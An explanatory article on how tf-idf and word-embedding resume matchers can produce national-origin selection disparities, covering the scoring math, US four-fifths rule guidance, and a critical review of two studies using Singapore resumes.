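# National-origin disparities in resume matching with word embeddings

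## Background on resume matching, national origin and selection rates

Resume matching automatically ranks job applicants by how closely the text of their resumes resembles the text of a job advertisement. Employers use it to screen applicants before interviews. A national-origin disparity in resume matching is a difference in how often the ranking selects applicants from different countries.

Employers use such software because they receive many applications. Deshpande, Pan and Foulds (2020), in *Mitigating Demographic Bias in AI-based Resume Filtering*, cite a figure from the job site Glassdoor of around 250 resumes per posting, of which four to six lead to an interview. It is harder to say how many employers use the kind of matcher described here. Deshpande and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which almost 75% of recruiters and talent managers used recruiting or applicant-tracking software.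 Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, a review of the field, report that 88% of organisations worldwide used some form of AI in recruitment in 2019, and that one in four recruiters used it in 2024. These figures measure different things, and none measures the use of text matching on its own.

### From text to shortlist

Every matcher follows the same basic steps. The program turns the ad and each resume into a list of numbers (a vector), scores each resume against the ad, and passes the best-scoring resumes to a recruiter. It usually cleans the text first. Li, Li and Lu (2023), in *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-Learning-Powered Automated Resume Screening*, remove web addresses and filler words such as "the", and cut words back to their stems so that "managed" and "managing" count as the same word. After cleaning, the methods differ mainly in how they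 build the vector.

The older method, tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), represents a resume as a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. Each entry is the number of times the resume uses the word, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer resumes. In a pool of 1,000 resumes, one common version of the formula, with base-10 logarithms, gives a word that occurs in all 1,000 a factor of log(1,000/1,000), or 0, so "experience" probably gets a weight near 0. A word that occurs in only 10 resumes gets a factor of log(1,000/10), or 2, so its weight is 6 in a resume that uses it three times. Because the factor depends only on rarity, the name of a town gets the same factor as an equally rare skill. The method also matches only exact words, so a resume with "bookkeeper" instead of "accountant" gets no credit for matching "accountant" in an ad.

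Word embeddings avoid the exact-word problem by representing each word as a fixed list of numbers, or vector, which a program learns from the words that tend to occur around it in a large body of text. Two popular sets are Word2Vec and GloVe. Word2Vec uses a two-layer neural network to learn word associations, and the version that Li and colleagues use comes from Google News. GloVe relies more on raw counts of how often words occur together, and they describe it as a product of Wikipedia. In their example, "accountant" becomes 300 numbers in Word2Vec, starting 0.318, −0.234, −0.205, and 100 numbers in GloVe, starting 0.205, −0.452, 0.265. A reader can't interpret the individual numbers or meaningfully compare the two lists. Within one set, however, words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "accountant" should be close to "bookkeeper" and far from "nurse".

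Getting from words to a whole resume takes one more step, and the simplest version is addition. Li and colleagues multiply each word's vector by the number of times the word occurs and add up the results:

R(d) = Σ fᵢ · W(tᵢ)

Here d is the resume, tᵢ is a word in it, fᵢ is the count of that word and W(tᵢ) is its vector. The sum R(d) is the resume vector, and the ad gets a vector in the same way. Word order drops out of the sum entirely: "the treasurer audited the bank" and "the bank audited the treasurer" come out identical. (Newer text embedding models do take order into account.)

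The match score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

As a toy example, suppose each word vector had only two numbers: audit (3, 1), tax (1, 2), payroll (2, 2) and nursing (0, 5). An ad containing only the words "audit" and "tax" would then have the vector (4, 3). The last column of the table shows scores for the same resumes based on plain word counts, with every word weighted equally.

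| Resume | Words | Resume vector | Score with word vectors | Score with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | audit, tax, audit, tax | (8, 6) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | tax, payroll | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| C | nursing | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Resume A is twice as long as the ad, but this doesn't raise its score because only direction matters. Resume B shares only one word with the ad but scores almost as well as A, because "payroll" points in roughly the same direction as the ad's own words. This is why embeddings appeal to recruiters, but it also means that words missing from the ad can change the score.

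Top-k selection then shortlists the k resumes with the highest scores. With k = 2, the shortlist is A and B, and C would have missed it even with a score of 0.95. Because the number of places is fixed, anything that moves one resume onto the shortlist moves another off it, and very small differences in score can determine which resumes a recruiter reads. The published tests use small values of k. Deshpande and colleagues took the top five resumes for each ad, and Li and colleagues took the top ten. A later section describes these experiments, which used resumes from Singapore.

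### What counts as national origin

Both of those experiments use a concept of discrimination from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2014), the federal agency that enforces the statute, lists as separate grounds. The EEOC's *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of National Origin* (1980) define national origin broadly. Their opening paragraph, *Definition of national origin discrimination*, covers the place that a person or the person's ancestors came from, as well as the "physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group. The cases of particular concern to the EEOC include attending schools or places of worship that a group generally uses and having a name associated with the group.

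Under later guidance from the EEOC (2016), the place of origin can be a country that no longer exists, such as Yugoslavia, and a perceived origin counts as much as a real one. A newer EEOC document, which the law firm Proskauer quotes, refers to people "from a particular country or part of the world" and also includes ethnicity, accent and apparent ethnic background. The agency has since listed the 1980 guidelines for rescission, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but Title VII has not changed.

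These definitions cover much of what a resume contains, which is relevant to anyone testing a matcher. The EEOC recognises a national origin group by schools, languages, memberships and names, all of which are ordinary resume content.

National origin is different from citizenship. An accountant born in Chennai who becomes a US citizen still has an Indian national origin. A separate statute, the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986, forbids discrimination by citizenship or immigration status, according to the National Law Review. Title VII protects US-born workers from national-origin discrimination too, as Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC’s Renewed Focus* notes in describing the EEOC's current interest in employers who prefer foreign workers.

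Race and ethnicity are harder to separate from national origin, partly because the EEOC's wording includes ethnicity. The resume studies blur the three further. Deshpande and colleagues give the major ethnic groups of Singapore as Chinese, Malaysian and Indian, although "Malaysian" is a nationality and Malaysia has large Chinese and Indian communities. Li and colleagues use "national origin", "ethnic group" and "demographic group" for the same three labels. Deshpande and colleagues sorted people by where they had studied or held their first jobs, so an ethnic Chinese accountant who trained and started work in Kuala Lumpur would count as Malaysian. This method seems a fair proxy for national origin in the legal sense, but it is a poor guide to ethnicity and does not indicate race.

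### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Once every resume has a label, disparities can be measured by comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its resumes that the process selects. The selection ratio is the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's, so it runs from 0, when none of a group's resumes are selected, to 1, when all the rates are equal. In an example from Mujtaba and Mahapatra, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants, so the selection rates are 60% and 30%, and the selection ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. The calculation is the same when the groups are countries.

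The usual yardstick for this number is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under that rule the EEOC (1978) and other federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure works against a group whatever its purpose. A ratio of 0.5 is well below the line. The guidelines hedge the rule in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. (The rule's legal force, which is now in dispute, is a separate matter from its arithmetic.)

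The caveat about small numbers matters a great deal for shortlists. Suppose the pool holds 60 resumes from one country and 40 from another, and the matcher picks ten. A split of six and four gives both groups a selection rate of 10%, for a ratio of 1. If the split is seven and three instead, the rates become 11.7% and 7.5%, and the ratio drops to 0.64. In this pool every split other than six and four gives a ratio below 0.8, and an employer picking ten resumes at random would get one of those other splits about 74% of the time. A single shortlist of ten is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and a tester has to look at many ads or at much longer shortlists.

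A selection ratio is hard to interpret without knowing k, the length of the shortlist. Li and colleagues point out that a very small k makes a ratio of 0 likely, because some group may have no one selected, while a k close to the size of the whole pool pushes the ratio towards 1 and hides any bias.

The choice of groups also matters. The four-fifths rule refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group", and the accompanying record-keeping categories include a single one for Asians, which would cover most applicants from China, India and Malaysia. If an employer kept its records this way, its matcher could shortlist Indian candidates ten times as often as Chinese ones without the disparity appearing in its figures.

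The ratio also does not measure who could do the job. Li and colleagues treat a screen as fair when each group's share of the shortlist matches its share of the pool, so a group with a third of the resumes gets a third of the places. Deshpande and colleagues want candidates from all three countries to have equal chances and also want selection to depend only on qualifications. Those two goals are compatible only if the groups are equally qualified for the advertised job. If they are not, a ratio below 1 may reflect differences in qualifications, the matcher, or both.

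### Gaps that people produce without software

Human recruiters provide a baseline for comparison. The standard way to measure their behaviour is a field experiment in which researchers send employers made-up resumes, vary a detail such as the name, and count who gets a call. Deshpande and colleagues summarise one such US experiment, in which white-sounding names drew almost 50% more interview calls than African-American-sounding ones. That is a selection ratio of about 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. Higher resume quality raised calls by 30% for the white-sounding names but only marginally for the African-American-sounding ones.

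That experiment concerned race, so it shows how much a name can matter to an employer but does not measure a gap between applicants from different countries. Deshpande and colleagues also cite a 2009 study of a Canadian job market that examined ethnic as well as racial discrimination, which is closer to the subject of national origin.

Software that learns from past decisions can pick up such habits directly. Deshpande and colleagues describe a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* in which a medical school built a computer model to screen applicants. The model learned the bias in the school's earlier decisions and discriminated against women and people whose first language was not English.

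A matcher that adds up word vectors and compares them by cosine has no record of which applicants an employer liked and no field for national origin. Its vectors come from news stories or an encyclopaedia. Li and colleagues nonetheless report that ads and resumes from the same group can match at a higher rate, and they expect that companies run by people of one ethnicity would end up attracting and hiring only people of that ethnicity.

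A low selection ratio does not establish that a matcher favours candidates from the ad's own country. Suppose two countries have 50 resumes and one ad each. If the matcher shortlists eight candidates from the ad's own country and two from the other for each ad, the ratio is 0.25 for either ad but 1 across both, because ten candidates from each country are selected in total. This is an own-country effect. If the matcher shortlists eight candidates from the first country and two from the second for both ads, the ratio is 0.25 for each ad and across both, and the ad's country plays no part. This is an overall group advantage, which calls for a different explanation and possibly a different remedy. The questions are therefore whether a matcher with no field for origin can still produce gaps between countries, and whether it does so by favouring the country the ad comes from.

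## How shared cultural vocabulary raises a match score

A matcher can favour one country's applicants even if it has no field for national origin, because its score depends on every word in the resume, including words unrelated to the job. A city, a school, a language or a turn of phrase shifts the resume's vector. If the words in the job ad shift its vector in a similar direction, the score goes up.

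Li and colleagues attribute this to culture, arguing that people with the same national origin tend to use similar vocabularies and have overlapping interests, so their resumes follow a recognisable pattern. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the pattern affects a match score, or why it would help a candidate with one ad and not with another. Both depend on how the score is calculated.

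### How the score compares words

Cleaning a resume leaves cities, universities, languages and hobbies in place, so they enter the resume vector, R(d) = Σ fᵢ · W(tᵢ), like any other word. The ad's vector is the same kind of sum, R(p) = Σ gⱼ · W(uⱼ), where the word uⱼ occurs gⱼ times in the ad p. The match score is the cosine:

sim(d, p) = R(d) · R(p) / (|R(d)| |R(p)|)

The top of the fraction is called the dot product. Because both vectors are sums, it multiplies out like a pair of brackets:

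R(d) · R(p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (W(tᵢ) · W(uⱼ))

In effect, the program compares every word in the resume with every word in the ad. A resume with 300 different words and an ad with 100 give 30,000 comparisons, and each one changes the total unless the two word vectors are at right angles. Exact word matching is the special case where W(tᵢ) · W(uⱼ) is 1 for identical words and 0 for all others. At most 100 of the 30,000 comparisons would then change the total.

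The denominator also affects the score. The length of the ad's vector, |R(p)|, is the same for every resume, so it can't change the ranking. The length of the resume's vector, |R(d)|, generally grows as the candidate adds words. A word whose vector points away from everything in the ad therefore lowers the score, because it increases |R(d)| without adding to the numerator.

Related place names can raise a match score because their vectors are close. According to *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), two words can have close vectors without occurring together, as long as they occur in similar contexts. "Shanghai" and "Shenzhen" could have close vectors even if no article mentioned both.

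In *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016) give an example from web search in which the vocabulary around a place name affected the score more than the name itself. They also compare every query word with every word in a document, and here they scored short passages against the single query word "cambridge". With ordinary Word2Vec vectors, a passage about Cambridge scored 0.120, a passage about Oxford that never mentions Cambridge scored 0.107, and a passage about giraffes scored 0.011. Replacing "giraffe" with "cambridge" in the giraffe passage, so that the query word occurred three times, raised its score only to 0.033. Oxford and Cambridge are both English university cities, so a shared country is only part of what the two passages have in common.

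How much a place name counts depends partly on the implementation. Word vectors differ in length, and longer ones have more influence on the sum. Mitra and colleagues scale each document word's vector to length 1 before adding, because length is related to how common a word is, but Li and colleagues' formula has no such step. Capitalisation can also matter, because the Google News version of Word2Vec has separate entries for capitalised words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) looks words up as written and tries lower case only as a fallback. A matcher that lowercases all text first may get a different vector for "shanghai" than for "Shanghai", or none at all, so anyone testing a matcher should check this before drawing conclusions about place names.

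### A worked example

Suppose word vectors had only three numbers, standing for accounting, China and India. Let "audit" be (1, 0, 0), "shanghai" (0, 1, 0), "mumbai" (0, 0, 1) and "shenzhen" (0.1, 0.9, 0). An ad that contains "audit" twice and "shenzhen" once then has the vector (2.1, 0.9, 0).

| Resume | Words | Resume vector | Score with word vectors | Score with exact word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
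| A | audit three times, shanghai once | (3, 1, 0) | 0.997 | 0.849 |
| B | audit three times, mumbai once | (3, 0, 1) | 0.872 | 0.849 |
| C | audit five times, mumbai once | (5, 0, 1) | 0.901 | 0.877 |

For resume A, comparing "audit" with "audit" gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, comparing "audit" with "shenzhen" gives 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, and comparing "shanghai" with "shenzhen" gives 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The total is 7.2, and dividing by the two lengths, 3.16 and 2.28, gives 0.997. Resume B has the same accounting words and the same length but lacks the 0.9 from "shanghai" and "shenzhen", so its total is 6.3 and its score is 0.872. With exact word counts, A and B would tie because the ad never mentions Shanghai.

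Resume C mentions auditing more often than A but scores lower, and adding more mentions would not change that. A resume containing only the word "audit" scores 0.919 against this ad, and a resume that also mentions Mumbai can approach that score but never reach it. Compared with the audit-only resume, "shanghai" adds about 0.077 and "mumbai" subtracts about 0.047, which together account for the gap between A and B. A candidate can therefore lose points for a marker of the wrong country, as well as miss out on points for a marker of the right one.

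With a top-k cutoff, these differences determine which resumes the recruiter reads. If the recruiter reads only one, exact word counts would select C and word vectors would select A. If the recruiter reads two, word vectors would select A and C. B would be left out, although nothing in the program's data distinguishes B's accounting experience from A's.

The example exaggerates the gap by putting China and India at right angles. Mitra and colleagues point out that ordinary Word2Vec similarity is high for words of the same type. In their vectors, the nearest neighbours of "yale" were "harvard", "nyu", "cornell", "tulane" and "tufts". Likewise, "mumbai" should be fairly close to "shenzhen" because both are large cities, so the advantage depends on how much closer "shanghai" is. If the dot product of "mumbai" and "shenzhen" were 0.5 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged, B would score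 0.941 and the gap would shrink from 0.125 to 0.055.

### Origin markers shared by the ad and the resume

As in the example, national origin affects a match score most directly when the ad and the resume both contain markers of the same country. Li and colleagues describe how a word like "Shanghai" suggests that a resume or ad comes from China and raises their cosine similarity when it appears in both.

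Tf-idf can have the same problem, because identical words raise a match score even without an embedding. If resume A said "shenzhen" instead of "shanghai", its score with exact word counts would rise from 0.849 to 0.990. Deshpande and colleagues found "China", "India" and "Malaysia" among the most frequent words in the resumes from those countries, and tf-idf did not reduce their weight by much. This is because tf-idf gives more weight to words that fewer resumes contain. If a country's name occurs in every resume from that country and in no others, and each country supplies a third of the pool, the name gets a rarity factor of log(3), or about 0.48. A word like "financial" that occurs in 90% of the resumes gets about 0.05, roughly a tenth as much.

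Word embeddings extend the problem from identical names to related ones. The size of the effect depends on how much the vectors reveal about a place's location. Barenholtz averaged the GloVe or Word2Vec vectors of the words in each of 39,585 place names and fitted a linear model to predict latitude and longitude. For places the model had not seen, the predictions explained half of the variation or slightly more (R² of 0.50 to 0.59), mostly by getting the country or region roughly right. Within countries, the GloVe predictions barely correlated with actual latitude (0.06) or longitude (0.05). Barenholtz argues that places in the same country occur among similar words because they share a language, a currency, institutions and neighbouring places.

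For China, India and Malaysia, the correlations within continents are more relevant. These were 0.33 and 0.14 for GloVe and slightly higher for Word2Vec. Averaged word vectors evidently separate Asia from America better than they separate one Asian country from another. A model that predicts coordinates can also use small differences that barely affect cosine similarity, so these results show that the vectors contain geographic information, but not how much it affects a match score. Newer models also contain this information. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to estimate rough coordinates from the vectors that such models give to place names.

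Place names are the most obvious markers, but Li and colleagues also mention food, activities and education. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence for this in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, although they studied names and not resumes. They sorted American first names and surnames into groups by their Word2Vec vectors and looked for the ordinary words closest to each group. For a group of surnames including Lal, Vora and Haddad, the words included "saffron", "mango", "rupees" and "lakhs". A lakh is 100,000 in India, so an Indian accountant might well put the word in a resume and an Indian employer might use it in a job ad. For a group including Yu, Feng and Nakamura, the words included "noodles", "dumplings" and "yuan".

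These groups are broader than countries. Haddad is an Arabic surname and Nakamura is Japanese, and the group with Yu and Feng was also the closest to "ringgit", the Malaysian currency. An ad with Malaysian markers might therefore raise the scores of some Chinese candidates as well as Malaysian ones.

### Associations learned from the training text

The ads in the examples so far contained a marker, but an ad without one can still favour a group if training has left that group's words closer to the words for the job in the embedding.

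Researchers first established this for gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the Google News vectors placed computing terms closer to male names than to female ones. In their hypothetical example, someone searches a university directory for a computer science student, and two students' pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. The vectors would rank John's page higher. The matcher of Li and colleagues works the same way, with an ad in place of the query and resumes in place of the pages. Soon afterwards, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) found associations in GloVe, including racial ones, that match those psychologists measure in people. Their test checks whether one set of names lies closer than another to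 a given set of words.

There is less evidence on origin. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) ranked occupations by how close they were to Hispanic, Asian and White surnames in the Google News vectors. "Accountant" was among the ten occupations most closely associated with Asian surnames, along with "engineer", "professor" and "chemist". These associations partly reflect who does the work, since they predicted the Asian share of each occupation in the US census, though less reliably than the Hispanic scores predicted the Hispanic share. In a matcher, an Asian surname might slightly raise a resume's score for any accounting ad. But Garg and colleagues treat Asian as a single group, so their result can't explain a gap between Chinese and Indian candidates.

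*On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a test that uses nationalities directly. It pairs a sentence containing a nationality, such as "French", with one containing a word such as "good" or "evil", and a program classifies whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer is always neither. For roughly a quarter of the pairs, the program gave one of the other answers a higher probability. The scores suggested less bias than the equivalent test for gender, but the two tests use different words, so they are not strictly comparable. The test is also only indirect evidence about resume matching, because it links nationalities to words such as "evil" rather than to job terms such as "auditing".

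Removing names from resumes would not stop shared cultural vocabulary from raising a match score. Swinger and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose profile mentions a college sport. In the Google News vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Changing the sport on a profile could therefore change which job it matches, even though the profile contains no name and the sport is irrelevant to both jobs. They tested 2,713 such combinations, each built from two groups of names and two categories of words, and 99% showed the same pattern.

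One group of names, which includes Kamal, Maryam and Rohan, was closest to the cricket term "leg spinner" and, among occupations, to "shopkeeper". A line about playing cricket at university could therefore move a resume closer to "shopkeeper". Nobody has shown that the line would move the resume far enough from "accounting" to matter.

Shared associations are not always stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "bookkeeper" was one of the occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football", but they attributed only 20% of that association to gender, compared with 67% for "receptionist". A tester who finds that a country's words lie close to an occupation must also work out how much of that closeness has to do with national origin.

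### Phrasing that resembles job ads

Two accountants who have done the same work may describe it differently. One might write that she "prepared statutory accounts" and the other that he "was responsible for finance matters of company". If most ads use wording like the first, resumes that use it will tend to score higher, and candidates from a country where that wording is more common will benefit. This can happen even when no place name appears in the resume or the ad.

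Li and colleagues report that they could guess a person's national origin to some extent from writing alone, which suggests that a matcher could pick up differences in wording. Barenholtz gives an example of such differences in word vectors. For each of 15,923 common words, he measured how close its GloVe vector was to those of 33,500 places and correlated that closeness with the places' coordinates. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western places were closer to words associated with American universities and cities. The strongest correlations reached 0.45. He picked the most extreme words from a long list, so they illustrate the pattern but not its typical strength.

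Spelling also shows that embeddings don't always make disparities worse. A program that matches exact words treats "organising" and "organizing" as unrelated unless the cleaning step reduces them to the same stem. In an embedding, the two spellings should have very similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences. Candidates who spell differently from the employer could therefore lose less of their match score with word vectors than with tf-idf.

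### When the ad's country matters

An own-country effect raises a group's match scores on ads from its own country, while an overall advantage raises them regardless of the ad's country. Shared markers produce an own-country effect, because "shanghai" helps only if the ad contains a word related to China. If the embeddings associate a country's words with accounting, candidates from that country have an overall advantage in accounting, because every accounting ad contains accounting words. Phrasing can produce either effect. If employers everywhere write ads in the same international business English, the group whose writing is closest to it gains on every ad. If Indian employers write like Indian candidates and Chinese employers like Chinese candidates, each group gains on ads from its own country.

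The toy vectors can show both effects. The table below adds an Indian ad, which replaces "shenzhen" with pune (0.1, 0, 0.9), and an ad with no place name. The last column changes mumbai to (0.2, 0, 1), as if the training text had linked Mumbai with accounting.

| Ad | Resume A (shanghai) | Resume B (mumbai) | Resume B if mumbai leans towards accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| audit twice, shenzhen once | 0.997 | 0.872 | 0.877 |
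| audit twice, pune once | 0.872 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| audit twice | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.954 |

With the original vectors, each candidate wins with the ad from their own country, and they tie when the ad has no country marker. Their average scores over the Chinese and Indian ads are equal, so this is purely an own-country effect. In the last column, B also wins with the neutral ad, and B's average over the other two is 0.936, against 0.934 for A. This overall advantage is hard to see next to an own-country effect of more than 0.1, but it determines who is selected when an ad has no country marker.

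Real data can mix the effects in the same way. Deshpande and colleagues used tf-idf to map their resumes and ads. Many ads lay near the Malaysian resumes and fewer near the Chinese ones, which looks like an overall advantage for Malaysian candidates. But the ads closest to the Chinese resumes were the Chinese ones, which looks like an own-country effect. The map reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so distances on it are only approximate.

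Associations learned from news stories or an encyclopaedia can't explain the Malaysian advantage, because tf-idf isn't trained on either. The advantage must come from words that the Malaysian resumes shared with the ads. Those resumes may have used similar phrasing, described accounting work in more detail or shown better qualifications for these particular jobs, but a map can't show which.

### What limits the effect

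Resumes for the same job share most of their vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that words such as "management" and "finance" occurred at nearly the same rate in the resumes from all three countries. These words move all the resume vectors in the same direction, and the more of them a resume contains, the less a single place name can shift its vector.

In the toy example, one word in four was a place name, and the gap was 0.125. The gap is smaller for a longer resume that contains "audit" 30 times and one place name. Against the Chinese ad, that resume scores 0.932 if the place is Shanghai and 0.919 if it is Mumbai, a gap of 0.013. But resumes often repeat their markers, since a candidate may list a city for every employer and again for a degree. The formula multiplies each word's vector by the number of times the word appears, so with five mentions of the city the gap grows to 0.065.

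The effect of an extra 0.013 depends on how close together the candidates' scores are. Imagine 20 Chinese and 20 Indian candidates whose accounting experience gives each group the same scores, running down from 0.895 in steps of 0.005. A shortlist of ten would contain five from each country. If every Chinese candidate gets an extra 0.013, the split becomes six to four and the selection ratio falls to 0.67. An extra 0.03 makes it eight to two. If the scores were 0.02 apart instead, the split would stay at five each with an extra 0.013. A shared vocabulary dilutes the markers, but it also brings the candidates' scores closer together, so a small difference can decide who is selected.

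The number of markers in the ad matters just as much. Ads usually include a passage about the company, which may cover its offices, history and perks. Li and colleagues cut this "What to Expect" part before matching because it contains little about the qualifications they were searching for. In the toy example, removing "shenzhen" from the ad makes A and B tie at 0.949 and puts C first with 0.981. A vendor that feeds whole ads into its matcher may therefore see a larger own-country effect than researchers who trim them. Even with trimmed ads, Li and colleagues concluded from their results that the ads still carried a strong signal of national origin.

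Some of the shared vocabulary may come from the job requirements. An employer in Shanghai might ask for Mandarin and experience of Chinese tax law, and a matcher that rewards both is following those requirements, though the candidates who benefit will still be mostly Chinese. Deshpande and colleagues told their annotators to ignore language requirements when judging who was qualified, so a candidate who matched an ad on Mandarin could rank higher without being better qualified by the study's standard. A tester has to decide which markers count as qualifications before measuring anything, because otherwise one person could take a gap as evidence of bias and another could take it as evidence of good matching.

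## Testing a matcher on real resumes: two experiments from Singapore

Deshpande and colleagues tested a tf-idf matcher on real resumes in 2020, and Li and colleagues tested one that uses word embeddings in 2023. Both found large gaps between Chinese, Indian and Malaysian candidates. Both took their resumes from the same public collection, which Jai Janyani gathered from people applying for jobs in Singapore. Some of the same people are probably in both samples, so the 2023 experiment is not an independent check on the first.

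### Two samples from one collection

The collection holds over 1,000 resumes, divided about evenly between finance, management and accounting positions. Deshpande and colleagues read through it and chose 135 resumes, 45 each from China, India and Malaysia. Li and colleagues first used a program to label resumes by country, which gave them 64 Chinese, 31 Indian and 34 Malaysian resumes. After checking the labels by hand, they kept 48, 28 and 29, for a total of 105.

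The hand check removed a quarter of the Chinese resumes but only a tenth of the Indian ones, so using the program's labels alone would have produced a noticeably different Chinese group. The two teams also disagree about how many usable Indian resumes the collection contains. Deshpande and colleagues found at least 45, while Li and colleagues ended up with 28.

Each team collected nine job ads, three per country. Deshpande and colleagues used only ads for finance and accounting jobs. Li and colleagues took theirs from the job site Indeed and chose one management, one analytic and one accounting role for each country. People then judged whether each candidate was qualified for each job, for a total of 1,215 resume–ad pairs in the first study and 945 in the second. As far as anyone knows, none of the candidates had applied for any of these jobs.

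### What the matchers selected

Of the resumes that tf-idf selected across all nine ads, 11% were Chinese, 42% Indian and 47% Malaysian. The three groups are the same size, so the selection ratio is the smallest share divided by the largest, or about 0.24. (Deshpande and colleagues print an overall ratio of 0.0723, which does not follow from these shares.) The ratio was 0.727 for the Chinese ads, but only 0.053 for the Indian ads and 0.053 for the Malaysian ads.

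| | tf-idf (Deshpande and colleagues) | Word2Vec (Li and colleagues) | GloVe (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio, Chinese ads | 0.727 | 0.292 | 0.371 |
| Selection ratio, Indian ads | 0.053 | 0.165 | 0.250 |
| Selection ratio, Malaysian ads | 0.053 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Selection ratio, all ads | 0.24 (from the shares) | 0.309 | 0.428 |
| Match accuracy, all ads | 90% | 62% | 50% |

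The shortlists in the 2020 study may have been longer than reported. Deshpande and colleagues report selecting five resumes per ad, or 15 for each country's three ads. But the ratio of 0.053 is 1/19, which requires at least 19 selections from one group and one from another, or 20 in total. Ten resumes per ad would fit, since 30 selections could split into 19, ten and one. The 90% match accuracy for the Chinese ads also fits ten better than five, because 90% of 15 is 13.5 resumes. For comparisons with other studies, ten is probably the better value of k.

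The extra weight that tf-idf gives to rare words, including place names, doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. When Deshpande and colleagues used plain word counts, the Chinese share of the selections fell slightly, to 9%, and match accuracy rose to 93%.

With Word2Vec, Li and colleagues got an overall selection ratio of 0.309, which they call alarming. They don't report how many candidates from each country the matcher selected, so the counts in the next section are calculated from their accuracy figures. They describe GloVe as worse than Word2Vec on both fairness and accuracy, but their results support only the claim about accuracy. GloVe's selection ratio was higher than Word2Vec's overall and for the Chinese and Indian ads.

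GloVe may have come closer to equal selection because it was closer to picking at random. Li and colleagues' reviewers labelled 372 of the 945 pairs as matches, so a random shortlist would be about 39% qualified. Word2Vec did clearly better, with 56 qualified resumes out of 90. GloVe had 45, and its accuracy for the Indian ads was 40%, no better than chance if those ads had a typical number of qualified candidates. A matcher that fails to use most of a resume's content will also miss some of the origin markers, which should not count as an improvement in fairness.

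The two studies can't show that tf-idf is much more accurate than word embeddings and slightly less fair, as the table might suggest, because they used different ads and different people to judge qualifications. Deshpande and colleagues also don't report what share of all their pairs counted as matches. If that share was 80%, then 90% accuracy is unimpressive. Li and colleagues state that keyword methods have low matching accuracy, but they didn't test this by running tf-idf on their own resumes.

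### Why the ratio depends on the length of the shortlist

The most biased matcher possible for Li and colleagues' pool would rank all 29 Malaysian resumes first, then all 28 Indian ones, then all 48 Chinese ones. The selection ratio would be 0 for any shortlist of up to 57 resumes and would rise with each resume added after that. At k = 81, half of the Chinese candidates are on the shortlist and the ratio is 0.5. At k = 96, the ratio is 39/48, or 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the ranking has not changed.

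Small shortlists have the opposite problem, since even random selection tends to produce low ratios. Drawing ten resumes at random from the same 105 would give an average ratio of only about 0.4, because the ratio can't exceed 1 and chance differences in either direction lower it. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this is a general problem with such measures. They simulated 5,000 people divided into groups and found that every summary measure they tried, including the ratio of the highest group to the lowest, overstated the true differences on average. In census data on income, they found an apparent gap between racial groups in how often a model correctly identified high earners, but after correcting for chance variation they could no longer rule out that the gap was zero.

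It therefore matters how Li and colleagues combined their ads, but they say only that the figures for each country are averages over three ads. If they calculated a ratio for each ad and averaged the three, the expected ratio without bias is about 0.4, and the 0.330 for the Malaysian ads is barely below it. If they added up the selections first, the expected ratio is about 0.6, and 0.330 is further below it. They must have used some kind of pooling for the overall figures, because GloVe's 0.428 is higher than all three of its country figures and so can't be their average. With 90 independent random selections, the ratio would average about 0.75, so Word2Vec's overall 0.309 is hard to explain by chance alone.

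By the same reasoning, thirty random selections from three equal groups would give an average ratio of about 0.6, and would reach 0.8 less than a fifth of the time. In the 2020 results, the ratio of 0.727 for the Chinese ads fails the four-fifths rule, but it is a more even split than random selection usually produces. The ratio of 0.053 is far lower than random selection would plausibly give, but it is also very unstable. If one place had gone to the lowest group instead of the highest, the split would have been 18 to two and the ratio would have roughly doubled to 0.111. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) describes such jumps in a wide range of measures and warns that they can exaggerate or hide a difference between groups.

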